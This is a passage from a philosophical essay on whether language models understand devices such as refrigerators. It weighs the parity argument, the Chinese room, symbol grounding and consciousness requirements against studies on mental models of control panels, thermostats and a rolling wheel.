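The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Listeners always have to connect what they hear with other things they know. People who say that understanding can be passed on are thinking of cases where this takes no effort, while their opponents are thinking of cases where it takes a lot.

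Almost everything language models have learned about refrigerators comes from what people wrote. Students also learn most of their physics from teachers and books, so learning this way is not a reason to deny that the models understand refrigerators, though critics sometimes treat it as one. Whether a model understands them depends on whether it has connected what it read well enough to answer new what-if questions.

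### Machines as tools or as members

In 2017, Sloman and Fernbach argued that machines contribute to the community of knowledge but don't belong to it as people do, because they lack shared intentionality. In *You Do Not Think Alone*, Sloman explained shared intentionality to Cook using the example of a parent and child building a sandcastle. They pursue the same goal, each understands that the other shares it, and they rely on things they both know, such as when the tide will come in. If one runs into a problem, the other might help.

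Sloman and Fernbach contrasted this with satellite navigation. The device won't take the long way to your parents' house because you would rather be late, choose the road by the lake because the sunset is beautiful, or suggest staying at home because the traffic is terrible. Programmers could make it do any of these things, they wrote, but it can't work out what you want, adopt your goal as its own and come up with a new way to achieve it. They concluded that such a machine is a tool, more like a microwave oven than a person. They thought it was dangerous to forget this, and mentioned drivers who had followed their navigation systems into lakes.

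They argue that machines can't take the initiative and can't share a goal. The first claim is out of date. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, which can proactively browse the web, send emails and make purchases, using any accounts the user gives them access to. OpenAI evaluates them on everyday jobs such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. An agent that can read someone's calendar and messages has the information it needs to suggest staying at home because of the traffic, even if no programmer anticipated that trip.

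An agent can take the initiative without sharing a goal, though. A smoke alarm acts without being asked, but nobody thinks it shares the family's wish to stay alive. Keeping track of what the user is trying to do would be a better sign. For example, an agent that has ordered food for a dinner party might read that the guests can't come and cancel the order. This is much more flexible than what a smoke alarm does, but an agent can keep track of a goal without sharing it, just as a burglar can follow a family's holiday plans closely without sharing them.

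When two people share a goal, each expects something of the other. If a parent and child are building a sandcastle together and the child wanders off halfway through, the parent can reasonably ask why. An agent would look more like a partner if it told the user when it was giving up on a task, checked its guesses about what the user wanted, and helped with the user's part of the work. Developers could test for all of these behaviours. But Sloman and Fernbach said that sharing a goal requires awareness, that nobody knows how to program a computer to be aware, and that doing so would require an understanding of consciousness. If they meant that only a conscious being can share a goal, then helpful behaviour would not settle whether an agent shares one.

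Their requirement is also hard to apply to people. A driver has probably never met the engineers who designed the car, and they have no joint project like the sandcastle. Sloman and Fernbach could answer that the driver and the engineers are able to share goals, and would do so if they met to find out why the brakes squeal. That seems reasonable, but it means that most of the community of knowledge works without anyone using the ability that supposedly makes people members. The driver would benefit from the engineers' understanding in much the same way even if they were unable to share goals.

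Sloman has since spoken more warmly about AI. Some time after October 2023, Reynolds asked him in *Living in a Vacuum of Ignorance* whether he worried about people using generative AI as a source of communal knowledge. Sloman replied that we don't know how other people work either, and that their advice is at least as mysterious as a machine's. People sometimes make up reasons for what they do, and AI can too, he said, but researchers can examine the inside of a machine in ways they can't examine a person. He added that generative AI had given him more insight than anything else into how the mind works, though it wasn't "the full story". His larger worry was about the unforeseen effects of a technology that changes almost everything we do.

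This reply resembles the parity argument, applied to trust. If we take advice from people without knowing how their minds produce it, then not knowing how a machine produces its advice is no special reason to refuse it. He isn't retracting what he said in 2017, because shared intentionality didn't come up in the conversation, and a good adviser need not share our goals.

Heidari and Mohseni exclude current AI systems for a different reason. They accept dependence on a human expert because the understanding still exists in a member of the community whom others can question, challenge and hold to account. Current AI systems don't answer to professional norms, have no reputation at stake, and can't be punished as members can. Heidari and Mohseni accept that communities decide who counts as a member, that communities have changed those decisions before, and that future AI systems might qualify.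 Even then, they argue, what the systems understood wouldn't add to collective *human* understanding, which they think science should aim for.

That last point follows from how they define the aim of science, and is compatible with an AI system understanding a great deal. Accountability is a good reason to want a human engineer responsible for the vaccine refrigerators. But accountability seems separate from understanding, since an engineer who loses her licence understands refrigerators as well as she did the day before.

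### Whether a model's words borrow meaning from a community

A machine might also belong to a community through its words. Critics often say that a language model's words can't be *about* anything because the model receives only strings of symbols. In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied that these symbols have a history. Ostertag sets out and criticises their argument in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025).

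Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, rather than something true about Gödel or nothing at all, because his use of the name traces back through the article and many other speakers to Peano. Luke can therefore refer to Peano without any acquaintance with him or true beliefs about him. The same may be true of a language model, because it learned the name from people whose use of it has the same history.

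Ostertag objects that this argument leaves out part of the theory it relies on. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea that names pass from speaker to speaker, thought that each new speaker must *intend* to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from. In Kripke's example, someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor, although the name came from him. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a similar objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, who regard it as an open question whether language models have such intentions. Other philosophers deny that deferring to the community is essential, in which case models may not need these intentions.

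Ostertag also argues that a word's history alone can't determine what it refers to. "Water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. But whenever people have used the word in the presence of H₂O, oxygen was there as well, so both have the same place in its history. It may not help to add that speakers defer to chemists, who distinguish the two, because chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on what they are doing, and speakers would have to defer to the right uses. It is hard to see how speakers could pick out those uses without beliefs or intentions, which the appeal to history was meant to avoid. This problem applies to people's words as well as a model's. Ostertag allows that a model's words might refer, but thinks their history isn't enough to show it.

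Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument doesn't show that models understand what they talk about. Luke refers to Peano although the only thing he believes about him is false. A language model might likewise refer to compressors, thanks to the people who wrote about them, yet understand them no better than Putnam understood the difference between an elm and a beech.

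## The view that people understand in a way machines do not

Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he knew what a tree was. Someone who can't explain how a refrigerator works likewise knows what cold feels like, has had milk go sour, and can say why people want refrigerators. Critics who think people and machines differ in kind say that machines lack this more basic understanding. In their view, a machine doesn't grasp what any of its words are about, so its ignorance has little in common with a refrigerator owner's.

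### The charge of equivocation

An argument equivocates if it depends on a word whose meaning changes along the way. Critics can object that the parity argument does this.

1. Refrigerator owners lack mechanistic understanding, and we still say that they understand their refrigerators.
2. We say so because they understand what a refrigerator is for, which requires understanding cold, food and spoilage.
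3. Critics of AI deny that a machine understands cold, food or spoilage.
4. The owners' ignorance of the mechanism is therefore no answer to these critics, who were complaining about something else.

Ordinary speech gives this view some support. "Maria understands her refrigerator, though she has no idea how it works" is a natural thing to say. "Maria understands her refrigerator, though she has no idea what cold is" sounds like a contradiction. Apparently, we think understanding a refrigerator requires knowing what cold is, but not how the compressor works.

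The charge of equivocation applies to the strongest conclusion people draw from the comparison, that machines understand in the same way people do. Inferring this from the fact that both can lack mechanistic understanding switches from one meaning of "understanding" to the other. The charge does not apply to the more modest conclusion that a lack of mechanistic knowledge is not by itself a reason to deny that a machine understands, because that conclusion is only about knowledge of mechanisms.

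But the charge doesn't show that machines' lack of understanding is deeper than people's. Part of understanding cold is knowing that it slows the growth of bacteria, turns water to ice and makes people put on coats. Language models can answer questions about all of this, so critics who think models lack this part need to explain why the answers don't count. Another part may be knowing how cold feels. Critics who have this part in mind need to explain why someone has to feel cold to understand it. Lin grants that models can use information appropriately across many tasks, but denies that they have human-like, embodied, experiential understanding. A defender of parity could accept both claims and still ask how much experience is needed to understand a refrigerator.

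*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction within the human brain. It proposes that the brain's language areas construct only a shallow version of a sentence's meaning, and that deep understanding requires passing this on to other areas, which build models of the people, objects and places described. The language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog, which suggests that they don't check whether a sentence makes sense. Casto and colleagues consider early text-only models such as GPT-2 the clearest examples of shallow understanding without deep understanding.

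This makes the critics' distinction more precise, but it doesn't separate all people from all machines. People may get by with shallow understanding when they half-listen to a spouse complaining about work, and they can easily read "More people have been to Russia than I have" without noticing that it makes no sense. Some later models, even ones trained only on text, have developed separate components for language and for other kinds of thinking. Casto and colleagues caution that they have strong evidence for very few of the brain areas involved, mainly those for thinking about other people's minds.

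### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) makes the best-known argument that machines lack understanding altogether. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some people claimed that such a program literally understood the story, and Searle replied with a thought experiment.

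1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to the symbols he receives, and they identify every symbol by its shape alone.
2. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks.
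4. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French stories less well than English ones, and German stories less well than French. But he says the computer's understanding is "zero", like that of a car or an adding machine. Dennett would place a driver and a language model at different points on the same scale, but if Searle is right, the model isn't on the scale at all.

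According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. This doesn't quite show that the system understands no Chinese, because a person can contain a process without having access to what it achieves. For example, a man's visual system works out distances by comparing the images from his two eyes, though he may know nothing about the comparison. Searle insists that the memorised system knows only which squiggle follows which, and nothing about hamburgers. But this assumes that the system knows no more than the man does, which is what the two sides disagree about.

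The systems reply fits well with functionalism, which *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies as Searle's wider target. Functionalists think a state is mental because of its causal role, not its material. If so, a system made of paper and ink could in principle understand Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, and asks us to imagine the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes that copies a Chinese speaker's brain. But thought experiments like this may mislead us about scale. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic steps to produce one token. A man who did one step per second without a break would need more than 6,000 years. People have little basis for intuitions about what a system that large could understand as a whole.

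*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* looks instead at what the rulebook must contain. A Chinese speaker can add any two numbers, so the room must be able to as well. Four-digit numbers alone form 81 million pairs, and no finite list could cover numbers of every length. The rulebook must therefore include a general method, such as adding digit by digit and carrying.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements. The other calculates it from the strength of gravity $g$ and the time $t$:

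$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t^2$$

On one test, the table gets 83% of the answers right and the formula only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But the table has no answer for a time that isn't in it. Someone who judges understanding by test scores will prefer the table, while someone who cares about what is inside a system, or how it handles new cases, will prefer the formula.

Searle's Chinese room story makes it easy to picture the rulebook as a long list. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, agree with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese, since its rulebook is so primitive. They think language models do understand, because models respond to relations between meanings. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treats structures that researchers have found inside models as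 forms of understanding. Searle could reply that the man can follow a better rulebook just as blindly, carrying digits without knowing that they are numbers. That is true, but the man's lack of understanding doesn't show that the whole system lacks it.

Searle also considers a reply that closely resembles the parity argument, which is that we judge whether other people understand Chinese by their behaviour, so we should judge computers the same way. He answers that the issue is what we credit people with, not how we know that they have it. Searle doesn't deny that a machine could understand, since he thinks brains are machines and that some other chemistry might work too. In his view, understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, but he doesn't say which of them produce it, so his account gives us no way to check whether another machine has them.

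### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to things through the senses before any of them can mean anything to the learner. Others can then build on those, as when a child who has seen horses and stripes learns what a zebra is from a description. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) explains that Harnad faulted symbolic AI for lacking this grounding in sensing and moving.

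Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They imagined two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus manages small talk. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

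Bender and Koller argue that meaning connects words to what a speaker wants to convey, which is usually about something outside language. They say a system trained only on text encounters only the words, so it can't learn the connection. In their thought experiment, an octopus that has learned language only by intercepting two people's messages can't help one of them, A, use sticks to fend off a bear. This example supports their case less than it did in 2020, because a current model has learned from far more text and could give A sensible advice. But Bender and Koller could reply that the advice is useful only because A knows what sticks are.

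*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) develops this point with the example of an intelligent ant. The ant and a human listen to the same output from a language model. Each interprets it using their own concepts, which are completely different, and feels that the model is talking about their world. The paper compares training on text to learning a language only by listening to the radio, and concludes that understanding the world has to come before understanding language.

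Externalists about reference reply that a word's history can determine what it refers to, and Mandelkern and Linzen use this view to argue that language models' words can refer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an image classifier's label "class 949" is about strawberries because people used it for pictures of strawberries in the training data. Similarly, people wrote the text that language models learn from, and they meant milk when they wrote "milk". This reply answers the ant example well if history can fix reference, which Ostertag doubts. It answers Bender and Koller less completely, because a system can refer to milk without understanding much about it.

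A more direct reply is that many models no longer learn from text alone. The term "language model" now often covers systems that also process images, and *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses vision-language-action models, which can turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. An argument about systems trained only on text doesn't apply to these. Searle had already considered putting the computer inside a robot, and said the camera would only send more symbols to the man in his Chinese room. However, a person's brain receives only nerve impulses from the eyes. If those impulses can help give a person's words their meaning, Searle needs to explain why signals from a camera can't do the same for a machine.

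Learning only from words can leave gaps. In one test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and a model has to say what the person believes is inside. The older model GPT-3.5 could answer this, but often went wrong when the bag was transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) cites research suggesting that many such errors occurred because models had never seen a transparent bag, not because they couldn't keep track of beliefs. Explaining what a transparent bag implies prevented many of the errors. A gap that a sentence or two can fill looks more like missing information than a different kind of mind.

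### Skilled use, bodies and concern

Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) gives a different account of understanding a tool. A carpenter who is hammering well understands the hammer as part of a larger whole that includes nails, boards, a house and somebody's need for shelter, and doesn't think about it as an object with a certain shape and weight. The carpenter notices the hammer as a separate thing mainly when it breaks or goes missing.

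From the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used ideas like these to criticise AI. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Skilled people don't usually follow rules or consult facts about their tools. They respond to the situation with their bodies.
2. They notice what a situation calls for because they have needs and care how things turn out.
3. A computer has neither a living body nor anything it cares about.
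4. It therefore lacks the understanding that skilled use depends on, and adding more facts or rules won't supply it.

Someone with an armful of shopping can push the refrigerator door open with a hip, move the yoghurt to make room, and notice that something smells off, all without a theory of refrigerators. On Dreyfus's view, the understanding that people have and machines lack has little to do with knowing how the compressor works. Fenoglio (2026) notes in *Asymmetric Communication* that Dreyfus applied this criticism to neural networks as well as to programs that follow explicit rules.

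The obvious reply to the argument that understanding requires a body is that robots can learn from seeing and acting. It is also uncertain how much people's own understanding of language depends on their bodies. In a well-known study that Casto and colleagues describe, reading words such as "lick" and "kick" activated brain areas in or near those that control the mouth and legs. Some such effects have since been found to depend on the task, and others have failed to replicate. These studies only concern understanding words, though, so even if Dreyfus is wrong about language, he could still be right about the body's role in understanding an activity like hammering.

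The part about caring is harder to answer. A kitchen robot might throw out the sour milk, but it will never be thirsty or get food poisoning. A defender of the robot could point out that a vet understands why a dog wants a bone without wanting one herself. Dreyfus's side could reply that the vet has at least wanted other things, while the robot has never wanted anything. This looks like a real difference between people and today's machines. But a robot that can work out that the milk would make the family ill, and acts in time to prevent it, has understood what is at stake for them, and it is hard to see what else it would need to know about the milk.

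Fenoglio thinks people differ from language models in social standing. People take part in a practice in which others can challenge what they say and hold them to it, and a language model doesn't, however capable it becomes. Fenoglio allows that future institutions might give an AI system this standing. Like the accountability that Heidari and Mohseni ask for, it seems separate from understanding, because a model that could design a refrigerator would have the same standing as one that had never come across the word.

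### The view that grasping is conscious experience

According to Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, the physicist Roger Penrose said in a debate with Emanuele Severino that intelligence, as we ordinarily use the word, requires understanding, and that understanding requires some awareness. Bourget (2015) argues for a view of this kind in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*.

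Bourget starts with people who believe something without grasping it. Jane has known for years that smoking is dangerous, but she quits only when a colleague gets lung cancer. A student learns that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but grasps this better after picturing a basketball next to an apple seed. Knut Nordby, who saw no colours, knew a great deal about the physics and physiology of colour, but wrote that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours."

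One explanation is that grasping a fact means being able to reason with it, which is close to the idea behind what-if questions. Bourget gives several reasons for rejecting this explanation.

- Reasoning well isn't enough. Bourget can infer from the Sun's volume in cubic kilometres that it is bigger than a house and would make a bad tennis ball, but still doesn't grasp how big it is.
- Reasoning well isn't necessary either. Someone looking at a rectangle grasps its shape perfectly, even if they can't work out that two identical triangles would make one.
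- It is hard to say how much reasoning a given degree of grasp requires. It can't be a share of everything that follows from a fact, because infinitely many things follow from any fact and a person can infer only some finite number $k$ of them:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{k}{n}=0$$

Bourget concludes that grasping something in the moment means having a conscious experience whose content is that thing. People who are asleep still grasp what they know in a secondary sense, because they are disposed to have the experience when they need it. If this is right, a machine without experiences would grasp nothing about refrigerators, even if it answered every what-if question correctly.

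The objection about the limit is the weakest of these. De Jong and De Haro count the what-if questions that someone can answer, so they do not need to divide by infinity, although they do have to decide which questions matter. Bourget's cases about colour are stronger, but they may not extend to devices. Someone plausibly has to see red to know what red looks like, but it is much less plausible that there is a particular experience of how a compressor works. Bourget's best case for such an experience is that a person can check every step of a proof and believe the conclusion, but only later see how it follows.

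Chen and colleagues suggest a compromise. Perhaps people can form an accurate idea of love only by being in love, but the understanding is the idea, not the experience. Experience would then be one route to understanding, and a machine might get there by another.

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi deny that meaning depends on consciousness, arguing that meanings have a structure of their own. Once Évariste Galois and other mathematicians had defined a group (a set with an operation that obeys certain rules), the definition had consequences that nobody had yet thought of, so meaning extends beyond what anyone is conscious of. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that anything can understand a meaning without being conscious, any more than it follows that a textbook understands the theorems in it. In *No Consciousness?*, Masi (2026) takes the opposite view, that there is no meaning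 without consciousness, but accepts that human feedback gives language models some of the grounding Harnad wanted.

### What an unreliable feeling shows

People's confidence about zippers and bicycles seems to count against a requirement of consciousness. The argument would go like this.

1. If a felt sense of grasping marks understanding, people who have it should usually understand.
2. People often feel that they understand a device and then find they can't explain it, which is the illusion of explanatory depth.
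3. The felt sense of grasping is therefore a poor mark of understanding.

The second premise is a little weaker than it looks. Participants in these experiments rated their understanding, and a rating may or may not report a feeling. As Zemla and Corral found, people may also have been rating their functional understanding, which could well have been good. Still, Lawson's non-experts barely lowered their ratings after the drawing task, though many had got it wrong. The conclusion is reasonable for mechanistic understanding. People can feel that they know how a device works when they do not, and the feeling is not very good evidence that they do.

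Whether understanding *requires* consciousness is a separate question. Some participants in the experiments felt they understood and didn't, but a counterexample to the requirement would have to be someone or something that understood without being conscious. All the participants were conscious, including those who explained their zippers well. A defender of machines can't simply offer a language model as the counterexample either, because whether the model understands is the question at issue.

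Bourget also anticipates the objection. On this theory, grasping how a zipper works means consciously experiencing *how it works*, and a general feeling of understanding is a different experience. An overconfident person may have in mind only a slider going up and the teeth closing behind it. They grasp that much, but not how the slider presses the teeth together. The theory is therefore compatible with everything psychologists have found about the illusion.

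The findings do more damage to the evidence for the theory. Take the basketball and the apple seed. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, since

$$\sqrt[3]{1{,}300{,}000}\approx 109$$

If a basketball, about 24 centimetres wide, represents the Sun, the Earth should be a ball just over 2 millimetres wide. An apple seed has several times that volume. Someone who pictures the Earth as the seed may feel that they grasp how much bigger the Sun is, while picturing the wrong proportion. Bourget can say that they have grasped a similar but vaguer fact. But then they needed arithmetic, as well as the feeling, to find out which fact they had grasped.

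This is a problem for Bourget in cases where someone seems to grasp a thing better than before. If the person can also do more, such as estimate sizes more accurately, the better grasp might be nothing more than the new ability, which a machine could also have. If they can't do anything more, the main evidence of a better grasp is their own impression, and the research on devices is a reason to be wary of that. Jane's case is harder to dismiss because she did quit smoking. Bourget argues that it would be circular to explain this by saying that her grasp consists in being disposed to act on what she believes. A critic could attribute her quitting to the effect of her colleague's illness on her attention or her fears, though Bourget thinks a better grasp is the more likely cause.

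The unreliability of the feeling therefore doesn't refute the requirement, but it removes a tempting reason to believe it. People can't establish that they understand refrigerators and that a machine doesn't by pointing to their own feeling of understanding.

Anyone who uses the requirement to exclude machines also has to show that machines aren't conscious. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI & Consciousness*, argues that nobody, including experts, knows whether they are or soon will be. One leading theory holds that a conscious system has a "global workspace", which makes selected information available for flexible use throughout the system. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, write in a commentary on research into Claude Sonnet 4.5 that an analogue of this workspace appears to emerge in language models during training, though nobody designed it in. They call the finding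 a landmark in consciousness research.

However, Bourget's requirement concerns subjective experience, and a workspace may provide only what philosophers call access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction about its own results, which could arguably count as evidence of access consciousness in models but don't directly address whether a model experiences anything.

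## Whether knowing the mechanism changes what a user can do

Most people can make a phone call without knowing how the network connects it, which suggests that knowing how a device works often makes no difference to what people can do with it. If that stays true whatever happens to the device, critics exaggerate the gap between using something and understanding it. But if people who lack the knowledge do worse when conditions change, then competent use under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of understanding, and the same would be true of an AI system.

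### Learning a control panel with and without a diagram

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether knowing how a device works changes what a user can do with it. They used a control panel they had invented, so nobody could have used it before. It had a power switch, a three-way selector, two buttons and four indicator lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash.

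Half of the 40 participants first learned what was supposedly inside the panel, which fired the phasers, or energy weapons, of the starship in *Star Trek*. A diagram showed power flowing from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, which stored it. The selector chose an accumulator, and that accumulator's button sent its power to the phasers. This group had to answer 12 questions about the diagram and controls correctly before going on. The other half learned nothing about the inside of the panel.

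Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for when everything worked and eight for when something had failed. They practised each one until they got it right three times in a row.

| Measure | With diagram | Procedures only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Errors per procedure during teaching | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Correct just after training | 82% | 70% |
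| Correct a week later | 79% | 71% |
| Short cuts taken a week later, when one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The diagram helped on every measure, but people took 1,141 seconds on average to learn it. It then saved them about 76 seconds per procedure, or 760 seconds in all, so they would have needed about 15 procedures to make up the time. Someone who will only ever need three or four fixed procedures might do better to memorise them.

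The short cuts were possible because Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put unnecessary steps into some procedures. For example, if the booster's light stayed off after the power came on, neither accumulator could work, so pressing a firing button was pointless. The taught procedure included pressing one anyway. People who knew the diagram were three times as likely to skip such steps.

A week later, the diagram helped about as much with faults as it did when nothing was wrong. Averaged over the eight faults, people with the diagram were right 59% of the time and the others 51%. When nothing was wrong, the figures were 98% and 91%. The diagram probably gave no extra help with faults because both groups had already learned what to do about each one and could rely on memory.

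Almost everyone mishandled one fault. If the main accumulator's light was on but its button did nothing, the phasers themselves had to be broken, so trying the other accumulator was useless, but most people tried it anyway. A week later, only 11% of those with the diagram handled this fault correctly, against 21% of the others. The diagram contained everything needed to work it out, and the group given it had passed a test on it. People with the diagram were also more likely to give up without pressing a firing button when the panel could still have worked, which accounted for 28% of their errors, compared with 5% of the other group's.

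In a second experiment, ten people had to work out how to operate the panel without being taught any procedures, thinking aloud as they did so. Five of them had the diagram. They needed an average of 7.4 actions to make the light flash for the first time, close to the minimum of 7 for the procedure they chose. Four of the five people without the diagram first found an easier procedure, with a minimum of 5 actions, but needed an average of 26. On their first run through the faults, people with the diagram tried an average of 9.2 actions per fault, compared with 23.1 for the others. Some of those without the diagram decided that the panel behaved randomly or that the experimenters were tricking them.

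By their third run, however, the people without the diagram needed only 8.2 actions per fault, about as few as the others had needed on their second. Knowing the mechanism made a large difference while the task was new and almost none after some practice. But pressing the wrong button harmed no one, whereas a person learning to use a crane by trial and error might be seriously hurt before getting that much practice.

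### The part of the knowledge that helped

The diagram group had learned several things at once, including a story that may just have made the task more fun. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated the *Star Trek* story from the explanation of how the controls connected to the parts inside. Some of the 30 participants learned only the story, some only the connections, some both and some neither.

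People who got only the story read at length about why phasers need so much energy and how "energon rings" store it, but they weren't told which switch did what. People who got only the connections studied the same kind of diagram as before, with dull names such as "buffer" and "pulser" and no explanation of what the parts were for. The table shows the average number of actions people tried before they had dealt with each situation.

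| | Learned the connections | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the story | 6.3 | 17.7 |
| Did not | 6.3 | 24.3 |

The connections accounted for nearly all the difference. The story may have helped people who knew nothing else, but the gap between 17.7 and 24.3 wasn't statistically significant. With only five people in each of those groups, Kieras could easily have missed a real benefit.

The knowledge that helped was therefore quite shallow. Knowing that the selector sits between the accumulators and the phasers helps an operator work out what to do, but knowing how an accumulator stores energy doesn't. Kieras and Bovair had drawn the same conclusion about telephones. Knowing how the exchange works is of no use to callers, because they couldn't do anything differently as a result.

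A refrigerator owner who knows that the coils at the back release heat has a reason to keep them clear of the wall. Knowing the refrigerant's boiling point won't help the owner, though a technician with a pressure gauge can use it to find a fault. Likewise, most of Lawson's cyclists could ride without knowing where the chain goes, but they would need to know in order to put it back on if it came off.

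### A wrong theory that often works

Kieras compared people who knew something about a mechanism with people who didn't, but outside the laboratory many people have a wrong theory of how a device works. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats and found two theories. According to the *feedback* theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. According to the *valve* theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace gives out. A man Kempton calls Bill compared the dial to a car's accelerator.

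The theories disagree about how to warm a cold room quickly. Suppose the room is at 12°C, someone wants it at 20°C, and the furnace can warm it by 4°C an hour. If $C$ is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree and $P$ is the furnace's power, then, ignoring heat that escapes, the time needed is

$$t=\frac{C\,(20-12)}{P}$$

On the feedback theory, $P$ is constant, so the room takes two hours to reach 20°C whether the dial is at 20 or 30. At 30, the furnace keeps running afterwards. On the valve theory, $P$ depends on the dial. If $P$ is proportional to the setting, turning the dial from 20 to 30 raises the power by half, and the room should reach 20°C in an hour and twenty minutes.

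The feedback theory is right for the furnaces Kempton studied. Someone who turns the dial to 30 waits two hours like everyone else and then has to remember to turn it down. But in a Welsh survey of residents of 38 houses, cited by Kempton, 62% said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held at least part of the valve theory.

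The valve theory is wrong but works surprisingly well in practice. When the air in a cold house reaches 20°C, the walls and people's clothes are still cold, so people don't feel warm yet. They would be comfortable sooner if they set the thermostat higher for a while, as someone who holds the valve theory would. This gives the valve theory little advantage, since someone who holds the feedback theory can also choose warmer air for the first hour.

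Kempton's example about saving fuel at night is better. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, insisted that turning the heating down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to warm the whole house up again in the morning. He had the thermostat right but had left out the heat that escapes through the walls, which depends on how much warmer it is inside than outside:

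$$\text{rate of heat loss}=K\,(T_{\text{inside}}-T_{\text{outside}})$$

Here $K$ depends on the house's size and insulation. When it is 0°C outside, a house at 20°C loses heat a quarter faster than a house at 16°C. Reheating the house in the morning takes only the heat it gave up while cooling, so the two cancel out and the lower overnight losses are a saving. People with the valve theory get this right without knowing the physics, because they expect a lower setting to use less fuel. Kempton worried that teaching everyone the feedback theory could waste far more energy than it saved.

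The valve theory does worse when someone has to explain what the furnace is doing. Bill remembered his parents' furnace turning on and off at night without anyone touching the dial. He supposed it must have a more sophisticated thermostat. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten this idea and had probably gone back to using his own thermostat as before. Someone with Bill's theory might also call a repairer unnecessarily when the dial is set to 20°C, the sun has warmed the room to 22°C and the furnace is silent.

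The valve theory may also make extra work for people. Researchers automatically recorded the thermostat settings in one New Jersey house and found that somebody changed them at least once an hour whenever anyone was likely to be awake. Kempton suspected that the household believed the valve theory, but couldn't interview them and admitted that they might just have been arguing about the temperature.

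Kempton concluded that a good theory for designing thermostats isn't necessarily a good one for using them, which agrees with de Jong and De Haro's distinction between design and operation. It is also a reason not to judge users' understanding by how close their theory comes to an engineer's, since the husband's theory was closer than Bill's but would have cost him more in fuel.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

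In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues reported an experiment in Lille that challenged the idea that redesigning a device takes more mechanistic knowledge than operating one. They asked 140 French students to adjust a wheel to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which makes $12^4=20{,}736$ possible arrangements.

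The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set spinning, and on its balance at the start. A weight of mass $m$ at a distance $r$ from the axle adds $mr^2$ to the moment of inertia, so weights near the axle make the wheel faster. But the wheel gets a better start if the weights at the top and on the downhill side are further out than the others, because it is then top-heavy and tips forward. The best arrangement is a compromise between these two effects.

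The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and then the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that they would be equally fast.

In the 14 chains where students passed on only arrangements and speeds, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. Average scores on the test of understanding went from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10. The fifth students' wheels were therefore much closer to the maximum speed, but these students understood the wheel no better than the first, much as Dennett says natural selection produces competence without comprehension.

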